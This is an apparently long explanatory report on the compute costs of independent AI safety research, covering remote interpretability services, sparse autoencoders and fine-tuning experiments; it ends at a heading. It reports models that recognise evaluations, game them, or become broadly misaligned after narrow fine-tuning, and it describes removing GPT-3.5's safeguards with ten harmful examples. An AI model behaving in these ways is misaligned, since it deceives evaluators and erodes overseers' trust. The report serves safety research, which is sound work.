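# Can pooled or decentralized computing support independent AI safety research?

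## What does safety research use computing power for, and how can it be pooled?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, happens at the companies that build them, because those companies control both the models and the machines. University groups, nonprofits and individuals also do safety research, usually with far less hardware. One way to narrow that gap is to pool computing, either by having many users share one set of machines or by having many owners contribute machines to one project.

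Researchers call processing power "compute" and measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are individual calculations such as an addition or multiplication) or in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of processor that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

### Models, and what researchers do with them

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes layers of intermediate values, called activations, and then predicts the next token. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

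Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and outsiders can use it to change a model's behavior if they have access to the weights.

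Anyone who has a model's weights can run, inspect and change the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and developers anywhere may download, run and adapt the model, according to the company's statement in Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, stays on its owner's machines, and outsiders send it text and get text back.

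Interpretability research looks for the mechanisms inside a model. A researcher might feed a model thousands of true and false statements, record the activations at one layer, and search for a pattern that separates the true ones from the false. The researcher could then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model runs and see whether its answers change. Both steps require access to the model's weights.

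In a fine-tuning experiment, the researcher changes the model by training it further. For example, a researcher might train a copy on computer code with hidden security holes, then ask it everyday questions unrelated to code to see whether the training has affected its behavior there. This also normally requires the weights, plus enough hardware to train the model.

Evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. In November 2026, for example, the research group Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work (*Our latest work*). An outsider can evaluate a closed model through its owner's service, which runs on the owner's machines, so the outsider mostly needs money and permission. To evaluate an open-weight model independently, an outsider has to find machines to run it on.

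### Estimating memory and compute

A GPU works at full speed only on weights that sit in its own fast memory. As *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual rule, the memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bits that store each one. In bytes (eight bits each):

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter

Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At the customary 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights fill about 810 GB. A standard server has eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total, so the model does not fit. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, describes running the 16-bit version on 16 GPUs across two machines. At 8 bits, the weights take about 405 GB and fit on one server. The team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running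 models, recommends 8 bits for users with a single server and splitting the model's layers between machines for users with several.

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | about 200 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The bottom row shows a model the size of Kimi K3 and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026. A model that size needs three eight-GPU servers even at 4 bits, and nine at 16 bits.

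Quantization, which means storing a model's weights in fewer bits, can introduce errors. Meta's engineers found that their 8-bit model could score well on standard benchmarks and still produce a corrupted response now and then. They made several corrections, then used a separate model to grade 100,000 responses from each version, and found very little difference. That result is reassuring for most purposes, but less so for a safety researcher looking for rare behavior, because a rare oddity might come from the quantization.

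The rule gives a minimum, because a running model also needs memory for its cache (the stored results for the text so far), and compressed formats often keep some weights at higher precision. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the rule gives 60 GB in 16 bits, 30 GB in 8 and 15 GB in 4. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to further training, lists about 62, 34 and 18 GB.

Training takes much more memory, because for every weight the machine must also store the direction in which to change it and a record of recent changes. A common setup uses around 16 bytes per weight instead of two. That is why *What Broke & Why* assigns full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model to an eight-GPU server, although the weights alone fit on one GPU. The same guide assigns one GPU when a compressed copy of the model is frozen and only a small set of added weights is trained.

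The compute rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, hence two operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much again. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

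compute for running a model ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

compute for training a model ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers still use these estimates. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the training rule to more than a dozen small open models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends the arithmetic to later stages. For fine-tuning on examples, the token count is the number of examples times their average length times the number of passes over them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training favors those that score well. This takes ten operations per parameter per token: two to write the answers, two to check them against a reference model and six to update the weights.

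Converting FLOP into time requires knowing the hardware's speed. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training jobs reach only a fraction of that, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 30 percent for a large data center. At that rate, fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about eight GPU-hours, or one hour on an eight-GPU server. Pretraining Qwen3-8B would take some 1.6 million GPU-hours, or 22 years on the same server. Independent researchers can therefore do a good deal of work with models that others have pretrained, but very little that requires pretraining their own.

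Many of the largest open models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates about 104 billion at a time, according to a Chinese technology news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). It therefore needs about a quarter as much compute per token as Llama 3 405B, but seven times as much memory. An outsider working with such a model often has more trouble getting enough GPU memory in one place than getting enough compute.

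Both compute rules underestimate the computation needed for long texts, because they leave out a part that grows with the text's length. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this part because their texts ran to 1,024 tokens. By their formulas, its ratio to the rest of the computation is the text length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). At a width of 16,000, a text of 8,000 tokens adds about 4 percent. A text of a million tokens, which Kimi K3 accepts, would multiply the computation per token by about six in a model of the standard design, and designers now change the architecture to avoid this.

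Generating text is also far slower than the FLOP count suggests. The GPU must reread the model's weights from memory for each token, so its arithmetic units mostly wait. *What Broke & Why* records about 97 tokens per second for a 14-billion-parameter model on one H100, where the compute rule at 30 percent of peak would allow more than 10,000. Processing many requests at once recovers much of the lost speed, but an experiment that needs long answers one after another will still take more GPU-hours than its FLOP count implies.

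### Four ways to pool machines

Volunteer networks are the oldest kind of pooled computing. People install a program on their own computers, a central server sends it small pieces of a big calculation, and the program returns the results. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, is the largest such project so far. Volunteers are unpaid, which keeps the cost to researchers low, but their machines differ widely and can be switched off at any time.

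Other internet networks attract contributors with money or with tokens, which here means sellable units of a cryptocurrency, not pieces of text. Companies such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis Research and Covenant AI have trained language models on networks of scattered machines. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025, their largest pretraining runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest models. Some of these networks are permissionless, meaning anyone can join without an organizer's approval. Payment can attract data-center GPUs that no volunteer would have at home, but it also gives people a reason to fake their results, so the network has to check the work it pays for.

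In a national research cloud, the government buys or rents the machines, researchers apply with a description of their project, and the operator awards GPU-hours to the successful applicants. The National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States works this way, as does Britain's AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Researchers get professional hardware at little or no cost, but applications take time and safety projects compete with projects from every other science.

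Nonprofits also run clusters for particular communities. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, for example, has offered one to safety researchers. Companies sometimes donate GPU time directly, as the cloud provider CoreWeave did for EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that trained open models. An operator with a narrow purpose can decide on applications quickly and understands what the applicants want to do, but its cluster lasts only as long as donors keep funding it.

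Whether machines are shared is a separate question from whether they are spread out. Hundreds of projects share Isambard-AI, which stands on one site. Microsoft and Google are linking distant data centers into single systems that are spread out but not open to others. A volunteer network is both shared and spread out.

Computers in different places are harder to pool because the connections between them are slow. Home connections upload at around 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI, so sending one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes about an hour. GPUs inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes every second. Ten thousand separate test questions for a small model can still go to ten thousand homes with hardly any loss of efficiency, because each machine works independently. Slow connections are a bigger problem for ordinary training, where machines must exchange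 results after every step, and for models too large for one machine, where machines must pass activations along for every token.

### What counts as useful scale

The computing power of the leading companies is a useful comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines this unit by a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3. OpenAI's total was equal to about 218,000 servers with eight H100s each. It had quadrupled in each of the two preceding years, so it is probably much higher now.

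No pool open to independent researchers comes near that, but most safety research does not need that much. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its customers, and much of the rest went to developing new models. A pool is useful for safety research if it can hold the model, the experiment finishes in days or weeks, and the result helps us understand models that matter.

The memory rule determines whether the pool can hold the model, provided the links between the machines are fast enough. A thousand home GPUs with 24 GB each have 24,000 GB in total, over four times what Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at 16 bits, but no single one of them can hold even a 14-billion-parameter model at that precision.

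How long a run takes depends on the compute rule and on how many GPUs a researcher can get at once. Research works by trial and error, and *What Broke & Why* advises adding 20 to 30 percent to the budget just for failed runs. A pool that needs three months per run allows four runs a year, which is too few to diagnose failures.

It is harder to calculate whether a result matters beyond the model in the experiment. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but they are also the hardest open-weight models to fit on pooled machines. Many independent groups will therefore work on models a hundred times smaller. Some findings need only one clear case in a small model, for instance that a certain kind of training can have a certain side effect. A claim about how often the most capable models deceive their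 users needs evidence from those models, or at least a trend that holds across several model sizes.

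## Can independent groups study the insides of large models?

Outsiders who have downloaded a large model's weights often lack the hardware to run the model while they look inside it. How much hardware they need depends on the experiment.

### Reading and editing a running model

In the simplest experiments, researchers only read activations, for example to look for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. The formula for such a pattern, called a probe, has one weight for each number in the activation, so researchers can fit it on a laptop. Running the model takes nearly all the computing power.

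A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. To find out, the researcher edits the activations and checks whether the answer changes. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B. When the model completes a sentence about which city the Louvre is in, it answers "Paris". Copying one activation from a run about the Colosseum into the same place in the Louvre run changes the answer to "Rome". This technique, called activation patching, needs a new run for each patch, so testing all 126 layers of Llama 3 405B takes 126 runs.

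Researchers can use gradients to estimate where an edit would matter with less computation. A gradient measures how much the answer would change if an activation changed slightly, and a single backward pass computes gradients for every layer. If the researcher needs gradients only for the activations, not the weights, the backward pass takes about as much computation as the run itself. It also takes extra memory, because the GPUs must keep intermediate values from the whole run.

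Probes and patches work best when the researcher already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a way to search without knowing. It is a small second network that breaks each activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in f)

Here x is the activation. The encoder turns it into a much longer list f, in which the function σ sets all but a few entries to zero. The decoder adds up one direction for each nonzero entry to produce x̂, a copy of the activation. Training lowers the loss by making x̂ more accurate and using fewer directions, and λ sets the balance between these two aims. Researchers hope each direction will represent something a person can recognize.

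The compute rules give a rough price for each kind of experiment on Llama 3 405B, assuming statements of 20 tokens and H100s at 30 percent of peak speed:

| Experiment | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read activations for 5,000 statements | 100,000 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 17 seconds |
| Take gradients for the same statements | 100,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 34 seconds |
| Patch each of the 126 layers in turn | 12.6 million | 10¹⁹ | 35 minutes |
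| Collect activations for a small dictionary | 100 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7 hours |
| Collect activations for a full-size dictionary | 8 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 16 days |

Real experiments usually take longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute built *vLLM-Lens*, a tool that adds interpretability functions to vLLM, partly because the software most researchers use runs about ten times slower than vLLM. Most of these experiments are still short. The difficulty is getting 16 GPUs for a few minutes at a time, with the model already loaded.

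### Sending the experiment to the model

A researcher could ask someone with a large cluster to run the model and send back the activations. In Llama 3 405B, one activation consists of 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits. For 100 million tokens, a single layer produces about 3.3 terabytes. The 16 GPUs can compute this in less than five hours, but sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes three days. Sending the activations from all 126 layers would take more than a year.

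The experiment is tiny by comparison. Its instructions fit in a short text file, and a finished probe for this model is only about 33 kilobytes. It is therefore much more practical to send the experiment to the model and return only the result.

A team at Northeastern University in Boston runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers study the insides of large open-weight models. Researchers write their experiments in ordinary Python on their own computers, using NDIF's free programming library, NNsight. On those computers, NNsight loads only an outline of the model, with the size and type of each layer but no weights.

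When the code refers to an activation, NNsight records the operation without carrying it out. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this record an intervention graph. It contains the researcher's operations and the points where they connect to the model. A "getter" takes a value out of the model's computation, and a "setter" puts a changed value back in. The graph cannot contain loops, so an experiment cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run.

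At the end of the block of code, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where it joins a queue for the chosen model. The server then runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the connection points. A very large model is split across several GPUs, so NDIF gathers the slices of an activation, applies the operations, and splits the result again. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving. Programmers call this deferred remote execution because the researcher's computer defines the experiment and another machine runs it later.

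One loaded copy of the model can serve many people, because the graphs leave the stored weights unchanged. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, has a similar purpose, but it lets researchers run any code, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF's users take turns on one copy. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU, the typical response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. That is acceptable for experiments that last a second or two, but long training jobs would hold up everyone else.

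### How far the service closes the gap

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also measured how far interpretability research had fallen behind the models in use. They took 184 papers cited in a recent survey of the field and noted the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent. In 2019–2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model under study, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The sample follows one survey's choice of papers, and the team estimated some of the exam scores from model size, but a tenfold gap is too large to be an accident of sampling.

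Capable open models existed by then, so a lack of suitable models cannot explain it. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. Beyond that size, researchers have to split the model over many GPUs and adapt their code to the split. Bau directs NDIF and so has an interest in the argument, but the memory rule supports it.

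In the team's benchmarks, a researcher with a private set of GPUs needed about 44 seconds to load Llama 3.1 70B and 2.0 seconds to patch a batch of 32 examples. With NDIF, setup took 0.7 seconds and patching took 2.4 seconds. Remote execution was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. This comparison understates NDIF's advantage, since most of its users don't have such GPUs. Petals, a network in which volunteers each host a few layers of a model, matched NDIF's speed at plain inference but was much slower when an experiment edited activations, because it had to send them to the user's machine and back.

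The U.S. National Science Foundation pays for most of this. It gave Northeastern $9 million, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, supplies the machines. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each. Access is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only researchers and educational users with an American affiliation or collaborator are eligible. Anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware.

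An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the large server has about 1,130 GB. It can hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits or the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits, but not both at once. NDIF therefore marks both as "warm" and keeps only Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for the server even at 4 bits. The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025, so NDIF has narrowed the gap in size more than the gap in age.

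NDIF counts over 1,200 members in its online community and more than 110 published papers that used either the service or the library. It lists only 32 papers that used the service, which suggests that most of the research groups ran the free software on machines they already had.

### A European pilot

In 2025, a team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tested whether a small institution could run a similar service. The team installed NDIF's software on a single server with eight 48 GB GPUs (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, *eDIF*, 2025). They received 29 applications, chose 16 researchers from seven European countries, and gave them free access from May 12 to June 25.

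The server ran a 70-billion-parameter model on five GPUs, an 8-billion-parameter model on two, and GPT-2 small on one. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and needs about a quarter of a gigabyte of memory at 16 bits, but it occupied a whole 48 GB GPU because the software could not put two models on one card. Most users worked with the two smaller models and only occasionally with the largest.

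Requests rose from a handful in May to more than 700 on one day in late June. The server stayed up, although models sometimes froze. Users praised the remote access but complained that downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes. Many were still moving activations to their own computers, which the system is meant to make unnecessary. Users wanted to combine steps on the server, for example to select the strongest activations and fit a probe to them in one request, and to train dictionaries remotely. They also asked for newer compact models, such as Qwen and Gemma 3.

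About half of respondents estimated that eDIF had saved them 10 to 30 percent of their time, and a third estimated 30 to 50 percent. These figures are weak evidence. Heithoff and colleagues report that few users gave feedback, and the published percentages are all consistent with only six respondents.

The team also tried to run the software on a university supercomputer in Erlangen. It worked in principle, even on AMD chips instead of Nvidia's, but users could only have GPUs for limited periods. A service like NDIF needs continuous access to GPUs because it has to keep its models loaded between requests. Any plan to build one on an ordinary research allocation faces the same problem.

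### Dictionaries and tools that laboratories give away

Sharing trained sparse autoencoders saves even more compute than sharing a running model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 of them that Google DeepMind trained on its own chips and released for free. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model.

Training a single dictionary takes fairly little compute. One with 131,072 directions for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million weights. Eight of Google's older AI chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, so training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. The full set took far more compute because the team trained dictionaries at three places in each layer and at several levels of sparsity. In total, it used more than a fifth of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That is at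 least 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 58,000 H100-hours at 30 percent of peak, which would take an eight-GPU server ten months.

Storage was just as demanding. The activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model took up roughly 110,000 GB, and the whole project saved about 22 million GB. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them. But to train one dictionary at full speed, they had to read more than a gigabyte per second from disk, over 80 times what a 100-megabit-per-second connection carries. Dictionary training therefore suits a pool that has its disks and GPUs in one place.

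Training a dictionary for one layer of Llama 3 405B, with the same proportions and the same 8 billion tokens, would take about 7,000 H100-hours, including about 6,000 to run the model. Several groups could share the model run by collecting activations from many layers at once.

Outsiders can train smaller dictionaries without help. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained two standard types of dictionary on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, collected over about 50 million tokens, and used Gemma Scope for comparison. By the compute rule, one H100 can collect that many activations in about 15 minutes, and storing them takes about 230 GB. Anyone testing a new training method can work at this scale and use the laboratory's dictionaries for comparison.

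Google DeepMind announced a successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, in December 2025. According to a summary on Endigest, a digest of technical blogs, it covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and producing it required storing about 110 million GB and training over a trillion parameters. The set includes transcoders, dictionaries that imitate what part of a model does instead of copying its activations. Researchers use them for circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025 that maps how directions in one layer influence those in later layers as the model produces an answer. Anthropic later helped release a free version of its tools for small open models.

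Laboratories' releases affect which models outsiders study. In October 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reported finding no public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. According to the survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), *Circuit Insights* (2025) used transcoders to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

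Some newer tools need much more hardware. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. At Anthropic, the method helped to reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes internally represented its situation as a test when its output didn't mention this. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, training two full copies of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 13,000 GB of memory, more than the combined memory of 160 H100s. Anthropic released its code and trained versions for some popular open models, so outsiders can use the method on those models without doing the training themselves.

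### What research on open models has found

Several recent studies examine evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, safety evaluations can't show how it behaves otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with a probe built from simple pairs of test-like and ordinary prompts. The probe also worked on benchmarks it had not seen, and the direction it identified in the models' activations could be used to steer their behavior. The study also tracked evaluation awareness through successive training stages of Olmo 3, which was possible only because the model's developer published the intermediate versions. Other papers from 2026 have objected that such probes may respond partly to the format of exam questions.

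Such a probe is hard to check when nobody knows what the model "believes" about its situation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model in which a marker reveals this hidden state. The researchers tested ten probes against that known answer, including one that Anthropic had published, as well as two more elaborate methods for reading activations. Researchers can use the same design to check a laboratory's interpretability tools without access to its closed models.

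Two other results may lower the cost. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reports the finding in its title for models of up to 9 billion parameters, using dictionaries that others had released. The "memories" are the model's own neurons, so a researcher can study them without training a dictionary. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further and reports that most neurons are now understandable in models of up to trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds, outside groups could skip the most expensive step in the table above, although they would still need enough computer memory to run the model.

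### Do findings on small models carry over?

Skeptics can object that this work studies models that no longer matter. A 2-billion-parameter model lacks many of the abilities that make a frontier model dangerous, and a mechanism in the small model may be absent or different in the large one.

There is some evidence against this for simple mechanisms. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues studied the circuits behind several basic language tasks in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The individual components changed during training, but the procedure they carried out stayed much the same and appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Cammarata's essay extends the case to very large models, at least for the claim that researchers can make sense of single neurons. But the largest model in the Tigges study was about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the tasks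 were far simpler than deceiving an evaluator.

Other evidence suggests that small models may not show some of the behavior that safety researchers worry about. *vLLM-Lens* (Read et al., 2026) reports signs of gaming evaluations in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, but neither in smaller models. The six-model study did find evaluation awareness with its own probe, so the two studies may have set different thresholds or measured different things. Still, a researcher who had looked only at the smaller models in *vLLM-Lens* would have missed the behavior found in the larger ones.

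Methods seem to carry over from small models to large ones better than findings do. A probe or a patch works the same way at any size, so a group can develop an experiment on a small model and then repeat it on a large one. NNsight lets researchers run nearly the same code on their own machine and on NDIF. Repeating the experiment on a large model also takes less computing than many outsiders may expect. The AI Security Institute tested three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5 with 371 role-playing examples, using four servers with four H100s each. The run took 4 minutes and 26 seconds, or a little over one GPU-hour.

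## Can independent groups fine-tune models to study how they go wrong?

Fine-tuning permanently changes a model, unlike probing and patching. Safety researchers use it partly to create models with a known fault, which they call "model organisms" after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. Because they know which training produced the fault, they can study how it arose and check whether a detection method finds it.

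Researchers also fine-tune misbehaving models to test a remedy, or train well-behaved ones further to see whether their safeguards last. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. With Adam, the usual procedure for turning gradients into weight changes, this typically takes 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages of past gradients. A model with 32 billion weights therefore needs about 512 GB, most of the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s.

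Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices W and trains two thin matrices beside it, A and B, whose product adds a correction:

W′ = W + s × B × A

Here, s is a fixed scaling number. A square matrix in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26 million weights. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they have about 328,000 weights, 1.25 percent of the original number. The whole set of added matrices, called an adapter, has about 270 million weights. These take up about 4 GB at 16 bytes each, on top of 64 GB for the frozen model. If the training examples are short, all of this fits on one 80 GB GPU.

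The computation is also modest. Suppose a researcher trains an adapter on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 3 million ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

One H100 at 30 percent of its peak speed does this in about 32 minutes. This is an upper estimate, because frozen weights need no gradients, which saves up to a third of the operations. Full fine-tuning takes about the same number of operations but needs the memory of a server with eight H100s, which would finish in four minutes.

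Reinforcement learning takes far more compute, because the model has to generate its own training material. Suppose a run has 200 rounds of 64 problems, and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, averaging 1,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 205 million tokens. At ten operations per parameter per token, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 61 GPU-hours, over a hundred times as much as the adapter run. The actual time is usually longer, and generating the attempts often takes most of it, because GPUs produce text slowly.

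### Emergent misalignment

The best-known discovery from this kind of work came from outside the large companies. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, several of them at the Berkeley nonprofit Truthful AI, reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

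About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, rising to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the answers ranged from misogyny to an intent to destroy humanity. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it. Insecure code did not produce it either when the user had requested the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the result also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, since the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

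Betley's team depended on OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They also trained rank-32 adapters on open models, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct then gave misaligned answers 4.7 percent of the time. So an outside group could have found the effect without any company's help, but a 4.7 percent rate is easier to overlook or dismiss as noise than a 20 percent rate.

OpenAI researchers then extended the study in ways outsiders could not. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and in the reasoning model o3-mini after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million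 directions to look for what had changed inside GPT-4o. Strengthening one direction, which they called a "toxic persona", could make the original model misbehave, and weakening it could make the misaligned models behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

Much of the later work used open models. Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, a size at which full fine-tuning takes about 8 GB of memory. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and in one case a rank-1 adapter was enough. At the University of Bonn, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for personas in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*.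 By strengthening a single persona direction, they got models that had behaved well to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They then traced these directions to web documents about villains and domination in an open pretraining dataset. Outsiders cannot do this tracing for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its training data.

Other groups have asked how much of the effect exists before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Such a study needs access to the model before and after training, which open weights provide.

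### When the cheaper method changes the result

Drake and Eberstadt, both at Oxford, compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Betley's insecure code. They trained the adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on a single GB10, the chip in a desktop machine, and used eight H100s on a university cluster for full fine-tuning. The adapter-trained models gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time and the fully fine-tuned ones 0.3 percent. When they trained an adapter with the same software as the full runs, the rate was 3.5 percent, so software does not explain the gap.

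They suggest that an adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code separately, so the easiest way to fit the examples is to shift the whole model toward a misaligned character it already contains. This account fits their data, but they tested it almost entirely on one family of models. It also applies only to some training data. With bad medical advice, full fine-tuning produced misaligned answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 28 percent for adapters.

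The adapter's settings also affected the results. At the standard learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, a rank-1 adapter gave 10.4 percent misaligned answers and a rank-64 adapter gave 1.3 percent. At a lower learning rate, the rank-64 adapter gave more misaligned answers than the rank-1 adapter. A group that can do only one adapter run could easily mistake a product of its settings for a general fact about models. The comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning took 40 runs, covering two versions of the model, two datasets and two methods, with five repetitions of each combination. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the runs took only about 21 H100-hours in total, but half of them needed eight GPUs at once. The pair lacked the resources to test the next model in the family, which has 72 billion parameters.

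Their tests of remedies show why such comparisons are worth the expense. Presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 percent to zero, and two repetitions gave the same result. But steering the model away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the misaligned-answer rate from about 19 to 28 percent.

### Renting fine-tuning instead of machines

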